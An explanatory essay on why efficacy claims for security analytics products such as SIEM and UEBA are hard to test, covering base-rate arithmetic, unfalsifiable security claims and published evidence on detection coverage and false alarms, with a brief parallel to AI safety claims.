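# Judging AI capability and safety claims: lessons from security analytics products

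## Why claims about security products are hard to check

Security products are programs and services sold to prevent, find or investigate attacks on computer systems. Over the past two decades, their makers have claimed that they find attackers by correlating log entries, learning how users normally behave, applying machine learning and, most recently, using large language models. An efficacy claim is a statement that a product achieves a given result, such as stopping 99% of attacks. Buyers have often had no way to check such claims before or after buying. Developers of AI models now publish similar claims about what their models can do and how safe they are. The security claims are a useful precedent because many are old enough that we can learn from the evidence that has since appeared, or from the lack of it.

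The obvious remedy is an independent test, where the product's maker does not control the design, samples or publication. Commercial interests hinder such tests, but much of the difficulty comes from arithmetic and logic and would remain even if every seller were honest.

### What a detector gets right and wrong

A detector is a program that checks a stream of events, such as logins, file openings and connections to outside servers, and raises an alert on those it classifies as malicious. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) divides detectors into two types. Signature detectors compare events with patterns of known attacks, so they have trouble with new ones. Anomaly detectors learn what is usual for a machine or person and flag what is unusual. They may catch a new attack, but a patient attacker can train them to accept malicious activity as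 normal.

Each event has one of four outcomes. If the product raises an alert, the result is a true positive when the event is malicious and a false positive when it is harmless. If it raises no alert, the result is a false negative, or missed attack, when the event is malicious and a true negative when it is harmless.

Sellers and buyers summarise these outcomes with ratios that are easy to confuse. The detection rate is the share of malicious events that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged events that are malicious. A detector with a low false positive rate can still have low precision, because harmless events usually far outnumber malicious ones, and flagging even a small share of them can produce more false alerts than true ones.

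Take a network with 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious. That proportion, 1 in 100,000, is the base rate: how common the thing looked for is among everything examined. Suppose the detector has a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, figures that any brochure would be glad to print. An average day then looks like this:

| | 10 malicious events | 999,990 harmless events |
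|---|---|---|
| Alert | about 10 | about 1,000 |
| No alert | about 0.1 | about 998,990 |

The staff receive some 1,010 alerts, of which about 10 are real, so precision is about 1%. For a base rate *b*, a detection rate *d* and a false positive rate *f*, the general formula is

precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Because *b* is so small, false alerts far outnumber true ones. Raising the detection rate to 100% leaves precision at about 1%. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, raises precision to about 9%, and cutting it a hundredfold raises precision to about 50%.

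Axelsson's own figures differ slightly but support the same conclusion. He imagined a small site with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be true. He found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, so he drew on research on power stations, paper mills and large ships, and inferred that most operators would lose trust in a device well before half of its alarms were false. In the test results published by then, anomaly detectors missed his requirement by a factor of ten or more, while a few other systems came close. He added that proving the standard unattainable would take as much further work as proving it attainable.

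The base rate also explains how a seller and a customer can truthfully report very different results for the same product. On a test set in which half the events are attacks, the same detector shown in the table would have a precision of 99.9%. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because this detector classifies 99.9% of the day's events correctly, while a program that never raised an alert would score 99.999%.

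Several replies to this argument have some force. One is that the result depends on what counts as an event. Axelsson grants that an intruder who poses as a legitimate user may leave traces in far more than ten records, and a detector that evaluates a week of someone's activity may well face a higher base rate than one that evaluates single log lines. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the dilemma that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, and proposes waiting-time policies to govern the response. Erbacher and colleagues (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revisited Axelsson's argument and asked researchers to study false positives as closely as successful detections. Such measures can change the numbers in the formula, perhaps by a lot, but a buyer still can't judge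 a detector by its detection rate alone. The buyer also needs the false positive rate and the base rate on their own network, and that base rate is often unknown.

### What a breach can refute, and what nothing can

Most buyers care less about rates than about not suffering a breach. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, asked what anyone can establish about that. Call a system secure if it will avoid bad outcomes. One breach shows that a system is not secure. No observation shows that a system is secure, because the future in question has no end date, and any number of quiet years is compatible with a breach next week. (A statement that an AI system is safe has the same shape.)

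Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used this asymmetry to distinguish two claims that are easy to confuse. "X is sufficient for security" means that every system with X is secure, so a single breach of a system with X refutes it. "X is necessary for security" means that every secure system has X. Refuting that would require a secure system without X, and nobody can identify a secure system. Breaches of systems without X are consistent with the claim, and so are systems without X that have not been breached so far. Herley mentions that he had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but by his own argument this does not refute the view that such passwords are insecure. The view could be refuted only if it came with a deadline, such as a prediction that somebody will guess the password within a year.

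Weakening the claim from "X is necessary" to "X improves security" does not make it much easier to check. If people who use X fare better than people who do not, the claim has support. But if there is no difference, X's defenders can offer plausible explanations. X may help only in conditions that did not arise during the study, as lifeboats help only when a ship sinks. Attackers may have ignored the weakness because they had an easier way in. Or the attack may be so rare that the study was too small to detect it. Herley proposes that claimants state beforehand the conditions under which X should make a visible difference. If those conditions hold and no difference appears, the claim is false.

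Without such conditions, a new attack can always justify adding a defence, but no observation can justify removing one, so defences pile up and nobody can rank them by how much they do. Herley also points out that evidence consistent with "X is enough" is equally consistent with "X is indispensable", which makes it easy to move from the first claim to the second, which cannot be refuted. This is convenient for anyone selling X, and it requires no dishonesty.

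The argument applies to statements that customers *need* a class of product, and to statements that a product "strengthens" their security without further detail. It does not apply to "stops 99% of attacks". One breach would not refute that claim, since the breach may belong to the other 1%, but a tester with a fair sample of attacks and a count of the failures could easily refute it. The problem with claims of that kind is who picks the sample.

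Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017), refined the argument by separating two senses of "security". If the word refers to harm in the real world, claims that a measure is necessary for security remain unfalsifiable. If it refers to a formal property, such as a password's ability to withstand 10<sup>14</sup> guesses, the property can be checked, but the claim that security requires it is true by definition and leaves open whether anyone will be harmed. Claims about improved *outcomes* avoid both problems. For example, data could contradict the claim that people who use X lose fewer accounts to hijackers than people who do not. However, reliable measurements of outcomes are rare in security, and Herley and van Oorschot concede that many defences are sensible even though their justifications are bad. They note that antivirus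 software may stop some attacks, but that the scientific evidence for using it is thin and the claim that it is "necessary for security" is unfalsifiable, since other defences might do as well or better.

Their account of password rules shows why it matters to distinguish unfalsifiable claims from testable ones. In the late 1970s, experts began to recommend digits and special characters, assuming that users would then choose something close to random strings. That assumption was testable, but few people tried to test it for about three decades, partly because the same source also advised storing passwords only in scrambled form, which made it hard to see what users were choosing. When researchers finally measured the rules' effect, it was not what had been predicted. The unfalsifiable claim "you need a complex password to be secure" rested on a testable assumption about how people behave,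 and as long as everybody repeated the claim, there was little reason to examine the assumption.

Refuting a claim is harder in practice than in logic. Herley and van Oorschot note that every observation depends on background assumptions, such as that the equipment was working. For a security product, the assumptions are that someone had switched it on, kept it up to date and configured it properly, and the seller can dispute any of these after a breach. They therefore prefer what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a severe test, one that a claim would be unlikely to pass unless it were true. Blocking a hundred samples selected by the product's maker is not a severe test.

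In a later response, *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, Böhme (2024) accepts the asymmetry and tries to use it. He argues that a good benchmark score cannot show that a defence works in general or will keep working. He recommends instead repeatedly finding an attack that succeeds despite the defence, then repairing both the defence and the system behind it. One of his examples is seL4, the core of an operating system, for which researchers had produced a mathematical proof of confidentiality. Four years later the Spectre attack, which infers secrets from tiny differences in a processor's timing, violated the guarantee because the proof had not covered timing. Böhme's method suits claims that a defence is sufficient, which counterexamples can disprove. It cannot test claims that a defence is necessary, and it only works if someone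 with the skill to find counterexamples has access to the product.

### Unfalsifiable, vague and merely untested claims

People who complain that a security claim "can't be tested" may mean any of three things, and each has a different cure.

A claim may be strictly unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation could show it to be false. An example is "No company is secure without behaviour analytics." More data or a better laboratory would not make this claim testable, so the claimant has to replace it with one about outcomes under stated conditions.

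A claim may also be worded so loosely that nobody can tell what would count against it. Herley's example is a condition such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker". If an attack fails, the seller can always say the attacker was not motivated enough. A promise to stop "advanced threats" has the same problem if the seller doesn't define "advanced". There may still be a sound claim behind the promise, and asking the seller to define the term will sometimes reveal it. In a 2017 IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, Herley recommended trying to describe the evidence that would prove one wrong, which quickly exposes a loose claim.

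Often, though, the claim is clear and testable, but the people who could test it lack permission or money. In 2000, Axelsson examined the most ambitious evaluation of intrusion detectors up to that time, which Lincoln Laboratory had carried out for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The detectors did much worse on attacks that were new to them, yet their false alarms did not rise. Axelsson suspected that this was an artefact, because the testers had varied the attacks but kept the harmless background traffic the same. He could not check because US export restrictions kept the data from him. He also could not compare the detectors' scores with other results, because the published study did not name the systems. Testing can also be too expensive. Herley calculates that if an attack hits one user in a million each year, showing that a countermeasure works would probably mean watching millions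 of users for several years. A large vendor may have that many customers, but it has little reason to publish a disappointing result.

This last sort of claim may well be true, and it could be tested with the right licence, dataset or budget. Critics who call it unfalsifiable are unfair to the claim, and they also demand too little of the seller by suggesting that nothing can be done to check it.

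### New names for old products

Category relabelling means giving an existing kind of product or result a new name, so that earlier evidence, including tests, seems not to apply to it. Not every new name is category relabelling, since products do change and some changes make old tests irrelevant. The base-rate formula offers one way to tell. It uses only the base rate, the detection rate and the false positive rate, so a set of rules, a statistical profile and a neural network with the same three numbers produce the same share of false alerts. A seller who says that old complaints about false alarms do not apply to a new category, such as user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), is implying that one of those numbers has changed, and should be able to say which one and by how much.

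Sellers of a disappointing technology can also keep the name and call the disappointment a phase. The best-known model of such phases is the hype cycle, which the consulting firm Gartner introduced in 1995. It plots expectations over time through an innovation trigger, a "peak of inflated expectations", a "trough of disillusionment", a "slope of enlightenment" and a "plateau of productivity". Every year Gartner places current technologies along the curve, and it calls the result "an objective map". In August 2024, it put generative AI just past the peak (Gartner, 2024). In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) critically reviewed the evidence because they thought it was still an open question whether technologies follow the curve. In 2024, The Economist's *Free exchange* column went through Gartner's past placements, extending work by the investor Michael Mullany, and concluded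 that the cycle "is a rarity". By its count, perhaps a fifth of technologies go from excitement through despondency to wide use, and many spread without going through the cycle. The column estimated that six in ten of the technologies that fall into the trough never come out.

These estimates are rough, but if The Economist's figure is anywhere near right, a technology in the trough is more likely to stay there than to recover. That matters to anyone who is told that a product category is just passing through its trough. Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrency, has seen Bitcoin's advocates use the curve this way, to excuse failure and promise recovery. A technology's placement on the curve can be more informative than the curve itself when it comes with dates, because the forecast can then be proved wrong. According to Prospect's *Escaping the tech hype cycle*, the 2024 edition placed generative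 AI two to five years from the plateau, which means it would arrive between 2026 and 2029.

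## SIEM: results that depended on the customer

Security information and event management (SIEM) software collects logs from many computer systems and uses rules to raise alerts. Gartner coined the name in 2005 for a combination of two older categories, and sellers have since added newer names. The customer largely decides which logs a SIEM receives, which rules it runs and who reads the alerts. So when a SIEM misses an attacker, it is hard to tell whether the product or the customer was at fault.

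### How a SIEM turns logs into alerts

A log is a dated record that a computer writes when something happens on it. A company's login servers, firewalls, laptops and cloud services all write logs, mostly in different formats. A SIEM handles them in five steps:

1. Small programs on the machines, or connections to cloud services, send selected logs to a central store.
2. The SIEM normalises the logs, which means that it splits each record into named fields and uses the same field names for every source. If one system writes "user=jsmith" and another "Account Name: JSMITH", both records end up with the same entry under "user".
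3. It indexes the records so that staff can search months of them.
4. It correlates them, applying rules that look for combinations of events, often from different systems.
5. When a combination matches, it raises an alert, and an analyst in the security operations centre (SOC), the team that reads security alerts and acts on them, decides whether it is real.

A correlation rule might raise a high-priority alert when an account has ten or more failed logins within ten minutes, followed within the next five minutes by a successful login from a country where that account has not logged in during the past 90 days. The failures suggest that somebody is guessing the password, the success suggests that they guessed it, and the new country suggests that they are not the employee. Each of these events is ordinary on its own, since people mistype passwords and go on holiday.

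This rule works only if the login server reports successes as well as failures and something translates network addresses into countries. If a software update renames the field that records whether a login succeeded, the rule stays on the list of active rules but never fires again. It may also raise a false alarm when an employee uses a VPN, which routes traffic through a server elsewhere, and it will miss an attacker who tries only three passwords an hour.

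### What the new name promised

Gartner's Mark Nicolett and Amrit Williams formed the name SIEM from security information management (SIM) and security event management (SEM). *Magic Quadrant for Security Information and Event Management* (Nicolett and Kavanagh, 2011) described SIM as log management and compliance reporting, and SEM as real-time monitoring and incident management. Such products were on sale before the name existed, and one of the best known, ArcSight, dated from 2000.

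Part of the promise was a list of functions that a buyer can check by looking at the product. By Gartner's definition, as SC Media quoted it eight years after the category was named, a SIEM should be capable of "gathering, analyzing and presenting information" from security devices, login systems, applications and outside threat data. A SIEM can also satisfy an auditor who wants the company to keep logs and produce reports, even if it never detects an attack.

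Catching attackers was the more ambitious part of SIEM, and it grew in importance. Nicolett and Kavanagh attributed SIEM's wide adoption to both security and compliance. Mello's *Gartner Magic Quadrant for SIEM 2016* reported that Gartner now saw threat management as the main reason to buy, in a market worth $1.73 billion in 2015. Kavanagh and Bussa's later *Magic Quadrant for Security Information and Event Management* (2017) defined the market by the customer's need to analyse events in real time "for the early detection of targeted attacks and data breaches". Under this definition, a product can belong to the market without evidence that it meets the need. Gartner's ranking of vendors did not supply that evidence either. When the SIEM vendor Splunk announced in 2017 that it was a "leader" for the fifth year running, it cited Gartner's two criteria, ability to execute and completeness of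 vision, neither of which is a detection rate.

### What analysts find in the alerts

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and then interviewed 21 people in seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. In the survey, 14 agreed that their monitoring tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. Estimates of the share of alerts that were real threats varied widely, with one respondent putting it at one in 100 and another at 50 in 200.

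The 99% in the paper's title comes from a single lead analyst, who said that the team knew 99% of its alarms were false positives but still had to look at them. When Alahmadi and colleagues asked what people meant by a false positive, the answers covered both false alarms and benign triggers. In a false alarm, nothing relevant to security has happened. One interviewee had a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes a table, so every sale set off an alert for a database attack. In a benign trigger, the rule correctly detects the activity it was written to detect, but that activity has a legitimate business reason. For example, a tool may correctly report every machine with a vulnerable version of Java at a company that knowingly runs many of them. The researchers concluded that the 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers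 and did not measure the technology's performance.

This is fair to the vendors, but it changes who is to blame more than the workload. A benign trigger lowers precision just as a false alarm does, and somebody still has to read it. We also can't tell from the study how common either kind is, because the researchers recruited through professional contacts and senior managers, mostly at security companies.

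In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where a SOC of nine people faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of the alerts belonged to successful attacks, the kind of result that a low base rate produces. Some 49% were benign triggers, and at least 27% came from failed attacks. Network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in those years. The alerts came from one of the tools that feed the centre's SIEM, so they show the input to correlation, not its output. The centre also runs an unusually open network, where legitimate connections may come from anywhere in the world.

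Results also depend on the people who read the alerts. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC six cases from their own systems. The analysts judged 83% of the cases correctly, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who would explain a case well. The percentages are rough, since the study covered only 12 people in one SOC. An analyst who dismisses an alert for the wrong reason will probably struggle to fix the rule behind it, or to tell whether the product or the company's setup was at fault.

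### Counting the rules

ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attacker techniques that the American non-profit organisation MITRE maintains. CardinalOps, a company that sells software for finding and repairing gaps in detection rules, has published yearly figures on how much of the catalogue its sample of working SIEMs covers:

| Year of report | Average share of ATT&CK techniques covered | Average share of rules that can never fire |
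|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 16% | 25% |
| 2022 | 20% | 15% |
| 2023 | 24% | 12% |
| 2024 | 19% | 18% |
| 2025 | 21% | 13% |

Most of the broken rules fail as the login rule above would, because a log source has stopped sending data or a field is missing. BetaNews' *Enterprise SIEMs fall short on detecting attacks* (2022) also reports a gap in the use of logs: 75% of the organisations that sent their SIEM identity logs, which login rules need, made no use of them.

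In 2024, SIEMs covered 38 of 201 techniques, according to Alger's *Only 19% of MITRE ATT&CK tactics are covered by SIEMs* (2024). A technique appears to count as covered once the SIEM has a rule for it, which can overstate coverage. BetaNews' *Poor SIEM configuration puts enterprises at risk* (2021) noted that one technique may require several rules, so real coverage was probably worse. A practitioner with almost 20 years' experience, writing for the training organisation SANS, described teams that map their rules to ATT&CK but have no systematic way to measure what "covered" means.

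The count can also make a company look more exposed than it is. Some techniques are irrelevant to a given company, and other products may detect the ones that its SIEM misses. *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (Markovic, 2026) reported on 14,652 detections that another seller, Conifers, had examined in its customers' SIEMs and in their endpoint, cloud, email and network tools. On average, these detections covered 64% of the techniques relevant to each organisation. Including more products and excluding irrelevant techniques both raise the percentage. Conifers still judged that 47% of the average organisation's detections needed attention.

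It also isn't obvious that a company should want 100% coverage. Craig Rowland, chief executive of the security vendor Sandfly Security, thinks that marketing drives the push for maximum coverage and that false positives do much more harm than missed attacks. Each new rule can add to the pile of alerts described above.

The small changes from year to year mean little, since the number of rules studied changed so much. The 2024 report drew on about 3,000 rules, while *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques* (BetaNews, 2025) gives a figure of more than 13,000 for the 2025 report. CardinalOps also has a commercial interest in how it explains the results. It estimated that the logs already in its customers' SIEMs would suffice to cover 94% of techniques in 2023 and 87% in 2024. It blamed the gap between those figures and actual coverage largely on slow manual rule-writing,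 a problem it sells a product to fix. In July 2026 Cribl, a company that manages log data, announced that it was buying CardinalOps. *Cribl Acquires CardinalOps In Move To Expand Into Security Operations* (Whiting, 2026) reported that Cribl's chief executive called the purchase the foundation of an alternative to the SIEM products that customers had "outgrown".

The figures may still be accurate. The share of broken rules is the most reliable, because a customer can check it by generating a test event and seeing whether the rule fires. But the figures all come from sellers, and people who repeat them may not say so. When the security company UltraViolet Cyber launched a competing service in September 2026, Help Net Security's *UltraViolet Cyber Equinox measures detection coverage against MITRE frameworks* (2026) attributed an average coverage of 21% to "independent industry research". CardinalOps's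 2025 report gives the same percentage, and if the figure came from there, it was not independent.

### The defence that the customer deployed it badly

Mike Parkin, an engineer at the security company Vulcan Cyber, gave a common reply to such figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *Study Reveals Alarming Gap in SIEM Detection of Adversary Techniques*: "We have the tools to make it happen." He conceded that deploying and configuring them well can be a challenge. On this view, a SIEM is a set of tools, and the product shouldn't be blamed for what a customer fails to build with it.

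The reply is partly right. Alahmadi and colleagues found that analysts distrusted many ready-made signatures but respected the correlation rules they had written for their own network, and six interviewees named custom rules as a strength of SIEMs. At the supercomputing centre, staff detected about two-thirds of successful attacks on the day they happened, though not entirely because of the SIEM. Expel's *How do you reduce false positives in SOC operations?* reports that the company, which monitors customers' systems for a fee, had written or improved 75.6% of the detections it monitored in 2025. The figure shows how much work a specialist team puts into rules, but not how well the rules perform.

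A vendor can use the same reply to excuse any result. After a missed attack, it can nearly always find a missing log, an untuned threshold or an overworked analyst, because nearly every SOC has all three. After a success, it can publish a customer story, as Splunk did when it said Webster Bank had used its SIEM to respond to threats faster. If the product gets the credit for successes and customers get the blame for failures, no outcome counts against the product. Herley's remedy of stating the conditions beforehand would work here. A vendor could specify the logs, the default rules and the number of analysts, and then say which attacks the SIEM will flag and how many alerts a day it will raise. A worse result for a customer who met those conditions would refute the claim.

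The defence also covers less than vendors suggest, because vendors control part of the outcome. They write the ready-made rules, and Elastic, itself a SIEM vendor, says that many security vendors refuse to reveal how they create and audit theirs. Conifers found that customers cannot inspect or change detections that a vendor controls, so they can only suppress or tolerate the noisy ones. And if hundreds of companies leave, on average, more than a tenth of their rules broken, the difficulty comes from the product as well as its users.

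A customer's supposed mistake is sometimes a response to the product's faults. Alahmadi and colleagues recall the 2013 theft of credit card data from the retailer Target, which had installed a malware detector from FireEye. The detector was not a SIEM, but the dispute is similar. It raised an alarm, a team in Bangalore passed it on, and the SOC in Minneapolis did nothing. Target's staff had also switched off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. A vendor could fairly say that the product had worked, but the same researchers report that most SOCs avoid automatic responses because false positives have made them unwilling to trust their tools with anything that might interrupt business.

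### What changed under the later names

By 2017 Splunk was selling an "analytics-driven SIEM" as a replacement for "legacy SIEM". This label and "security analytics" both reflected a real technical change. Vendors added statistical profiles of users and machines to fixed rules, which in time brought UEBA into the SIEM. A profile might detect the patient password guesser whom the login rule misses, but it needs the same login logs and adds a new source of false alerts.

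"Next-gen SIEM" has no settled meaning, but sellers often use it for a SIEM that runs as a cloud service and includes some of its own sensors or automatic responses. Gartner's *Critical capabilities for SIEM 2020* (2020) describes an early product with several of these features, from AT&T Cybersecurity. It ran on Amazon's cloud and came with intrusion detection and an endpoint detection and response (EDR) agent, a program that records activity on a computer and reports attacks in progress. Because the vendor runs the servers and supplies some of the data, the customer has fewer ways to get the deployment wrong, and the vendor has less room to blame the customer for poor results. Cloud delivery alone has not obviously solved the problem of coverage. CardinalOps's samples in 2023 and 2024 included two cloud services, Microsoft Sentinel and Sumo Logic, and average coverage stayed near a fifth,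 though an average over mixed products can't show whether the cloud ones did better. Security Boulevard's *We Love What’s Broken … Yes, This Of Course Means SIEM!* (2024), written by a self-declared lover of the technology, suggests that security data lakes, large stores that companies fill with logs, may make it more likely that logs go unused.

IBM's *What is security information and event management (SIEM)?* describes the current products as "AI SIEM", in which artificial intelligence automates much of the manual work of detection and response. That work includes writing and maintaining rules, where many deployments fail, so the change could matter. UltraViolet says that its service compares a customer's rules and logs with ATT&CK in under 30 minutes instead of weeks, and that its engineers then review every rule the software recommends. In a trial with one customer, the company identified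 a way to raise the number of techniques with rules from 59 to 136, out of 222, without more alerts. To learn how many attacks the new rules catch, UltraViolet or its customer would have to carry out the 77 additional techniques on the customer's network and see which ones raise an alert.

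## Behaviour analytics: finding attackers by unusual activity

A SIEM's rules describe what an attack looks like, so they do poorly against someone who logs in with a stolen password, or an employee who copies files they are allowed to open. User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) instead uses anomaly detection, comparing the activity of each user and each "entity", such as a server or an application, with its normal behaviour. In the mid-2010s, start-ups sold UEBA as a separate product. Larger companies bought many of these start-ups, and UEBA is now mostly a feature of SIEMs and other security products. There is hardly any public evidence of how many attackers the original products found or missed.

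### From a baseline to a risk score

Sadowski, Litan and colleagues (2018), in *Market Guide for User and Entity Behavior Analytics*, described the products for Gartner's clients while the stand-alone market still existed. A typical product works in four steps:

1. It collects records of activity, often from a SIEM, and adds context such as job titles from a personnel database.
2. Over 30 to 90 days, it builds a baseline for each user, such as usual working hours, machines and download volumes.
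3. It sorts users into peer groups with similar jobs or habits, so that it can compare each person with colleagues as well as with their own past.
4. It scores each departure from the baselines and combines the scores into a risk score from 0 to 100. Analysts then start with the highest-scoring users instead of working through single alerts.

Suppose the software scores an accountant's activity against a 60-day baseline. It gives 10 points for every standard deviation beyond the second, where the standard deviation measures how much her daily total usually varies. Anything she has never done before gets 20 points, reduced to 10 if some of her peers do it and raised to 30 if none do.

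| Today's activity | Her baseline | Her peer group | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads 90 files | Average 40, standard deviation 10 | Not used | 30 |
| Logs in at 11 pm | Never after 7 pm | Some do at month's end | 10 |
| Opens the engineering server | Never | Nobody does | 30 |
| **Risk score** | | | **70** |

Her downloads are (90 − 40) / 10 = 5 standard deviations above average. She gets 30 points for the three standard deviations beyond the second. If the team investigates everyone who scores above 60, it will investigate her today.

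Real products use more signals and more elaborate formulas, and few vendors in 2018 let customers see or change them. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a company of 200 people and compared formulas for combining the same signals from rules and baselines. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, plain addition found 2% of the attacks, while a formula that gave less weight to signals that fire often found 49%. Baselines that ignored the time of day raised alarms about nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 thefts that showed up as bursts of data copying.

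The accountant's 70 points measure how unusual her day was, and nothing in the calculation refers to attacks. They could be used to estimate how likely she is to be an attacker only if somebody had checked what share of people with 70 points turned out to be attackers. Sadowski and colleagues nevertheless described a score of 100 as "extremely likely to be an active threat".

### Why unusual is not the same as malicious

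The accountant's score is 70 whether a thief is using her password or she is working late because the company has asked her to add up the engineering department's costs for a tax claim. UEBA vendors were already trying to pick out the anomalies that suggest a threat, so Vectra, a competitor that sells network monitoring, was exaggerating when it complained that UEBA assumes all anomalous behaviour is bad. Still, telling the accountant's two cases apart requires knowing her current task, which is seldom in a log.

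The opposite error is harder to notice. Suppose she was already stealing files when the company installed the software, and throughout the 60 days she downloaded about 90 files a day, logged in at 11 pm and opened the engineering server. Her baseline now includes all of this, so the same day scores 0. Sadowski and colleagues warned that a user "can be bad from the start of profiling". Comparing her with her peers might expose her, but Sadowski and colleagues added that a whole peer group can also be bad from the start. They suggested rebuilding baselines from time to time, which helps if the misbehaviour has stopped by then, but otherwise the new baseline includes it too.

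Some people have no useful baseline because their jobs regularly involve unusual activity. System administrators and software developers, for example, may log in to unfamiliar machines at night to fix something that has broken. Sadowski and colleagues judged that profiling and machine learning were "still not sufficiently proven" for detecting suspicious behaviour among privileged users, developers and knowledgeable insiders, and that companies would have to write some of their own rules for these groups. These are also the people who could do the most damage. Yet six of the eight stand-alone vendors in the guide had detecting malicious insiders among their three main uses.

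### What Gartner told buyers in 2018

The guide is useful because Gartner had no obvious reason to disparage the category. It thought the technology was maturing and becoming more valuable, and forecast that spending on stand-alone products would grow 48% a year, from $50 million in 2015 to $352 million in 2020. But Sadowski and colleagues reported that vendor hype and terms such as "artificial intelligence" made it hard for buyers to evaluate what the products could do. Some vendors that offered UEBA as an extra feature still relied on basic methods, while others overstated how well their software could form peer groups, which customers might have to define and clean up by hand.

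Deployment was slower than promised. Many vendors claimed that their products could be running within days and then left alone. Gartner's clients reported that projects took three to six months to start and tune. Adding uses that didn't come with the product could require a data scientist.

Such delays also give the vendor a reasonable excuse if the product finds nothing in its second month, unless buyer and vendor have agreed on a date by which it should work. Sadowski and colleagues recommended testing a product for at least 30 days against needs the buyer had written down beforehand, and advised against choosing one because it turned up "novel and interesting insights" during the trial. This was good advice, because a program that looks for unusual activity will find some in a month of almost any company's logs.

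Few efficacy claims were precise enough for such a trial to refute. *Gartner Market Guide for User and Entity Behavior Analytics*, a web page where the security company Rapid7 offered an edition of the guide, states that UEBA products "successfully detect malicious and abusive activity that otherwise goes unnoticed". It doesn't state how much of that activity they detect or how many false alarms they raise. Gartner's table of the eight vendors gives no detection rates either.

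### Tests on invented companies and real logs

Researchers had already explained why good laboratory results in this field tend not to carry over to real use. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why anomaly detection was popular in research on network intrusions but rare in practice. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. It had succeeded in areas such as product recommendation, where a mistake does little harm. In intrusion detection, a false alarm wastes an analyst's time and a missed attack may do far more harm. Normal network traffic also varies so much that it is hard to define, and operators must still work out what each reported anomaly means. Sommer and Paxson thought evaluation was often harder than building the detector, largely because realistic public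 data were scarce.

Sommer and Paxson advised researchers using this approach to target one narrow, well-defined kind of attack and to understand why a detector works before trusting its score. Most of the UEBA vendors in Gartner's guide instead sold a single product to detect malicious employees, hijacked accounts and data theft.

For insider threats, researchers have mostly used computer-generated data from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT division. The data cover simulated employees' logins, emails, web visits and file use, with planted attacks, so a tester knows exactly what a detector missed. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) still describes them as the canonical benchmark, but criticises their limited variety of behaviour. Researchers sometimes overlook that the company is invented. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation, and Theory-of-Mind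 Reasoning* (2026) calls the CERT data "a real enterprise insider-threat dataset" and uses them to test whether a method works outside the paper's own simulation.

In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked five security experts to rate how realistic samples of the CERT data looked, and the average rating was 1.78 out of 5. The daily rhythm of activity seemed normal, but the contents did not. For example, one email reproduced in the paper is a passage about a ballet. The researchers then had language models generate new data by playing the staff of three small organisations, including some who attacked their employers. Four machine-learning detectors had F1 scores, which combine precision and the share of attacks found, between 0.91 and 0.96 on the CERT data and between 0.69 and 0.82 on the new data. Detectors trained on CERT and moved to the new data typically flagged all the harmless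 activity as well.

Yu and colleagues were presenting their own dataset, so they had a reason to show that the old one was too easy. Their dataset is also simulated, and about a fifth of its log entries come from attacks, far above any plausible base rate. The failure of the transferred detectors is the more telling result, because a vendor that develops its models on one set of companies and sells them to another faces the same problem. However, a UEBA product at least relearns its baselines at each customer.

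Canale tested behaviour baselines on three kinds of data, which shows how much the result depends on the test:

| Data | Result for behaviour baselines |
|---|---|
| Canale's simulated company | 56% of attacks found with 317 false alarms a day; 7% within a limit of ten a day |
| CERT's simulated company | 89% of attacks found with 291 false alarms a day |
| Real logins at Los Alamos National Laboratory | About 32,000 signals a day for logins to unfamiliar machines |

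The Los Alamos data includes logins by a red team authorised to attack the laboratory's machines, and researchers know which logins were the red team's. Those logins looked like millions of legitimate ones in which somebody used a machine for the first time. The detection methods Canale tried on these logs flagged red-team activity only once in total within the false-alarm limit.

These results may understate how well commercial products work. The Los Alamos test used a single type of log, without the personnel data or other context that a UEBA product would normally have. In the simulated company, the baselines were based on only 12 hours of activity, while vendors ask for 30 to 90 days. Canale's paper is also a single-author preprint. But detection was hardest on the real logs, as Sommer and Paxson would have expected, and a vendor with better results on real logs could publish them.

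### The missing record of true attacks

A customer can rarely tell from its own logs how well a product detects attacks, because nobody knows which attacks the logs contain. Suppose a company uses UEBA for a year, investigates 500 alerts and finds that 20 were real attacks. It can calculate the product's precision, which is exactly 4%. The detection rate is 20 divided by the total number of attacks, so it is 100% if there were no others and 10% if another 180 went unnoticed. The alerts, the analysts' notes and the customer's impression of the product would be the same in both cases.

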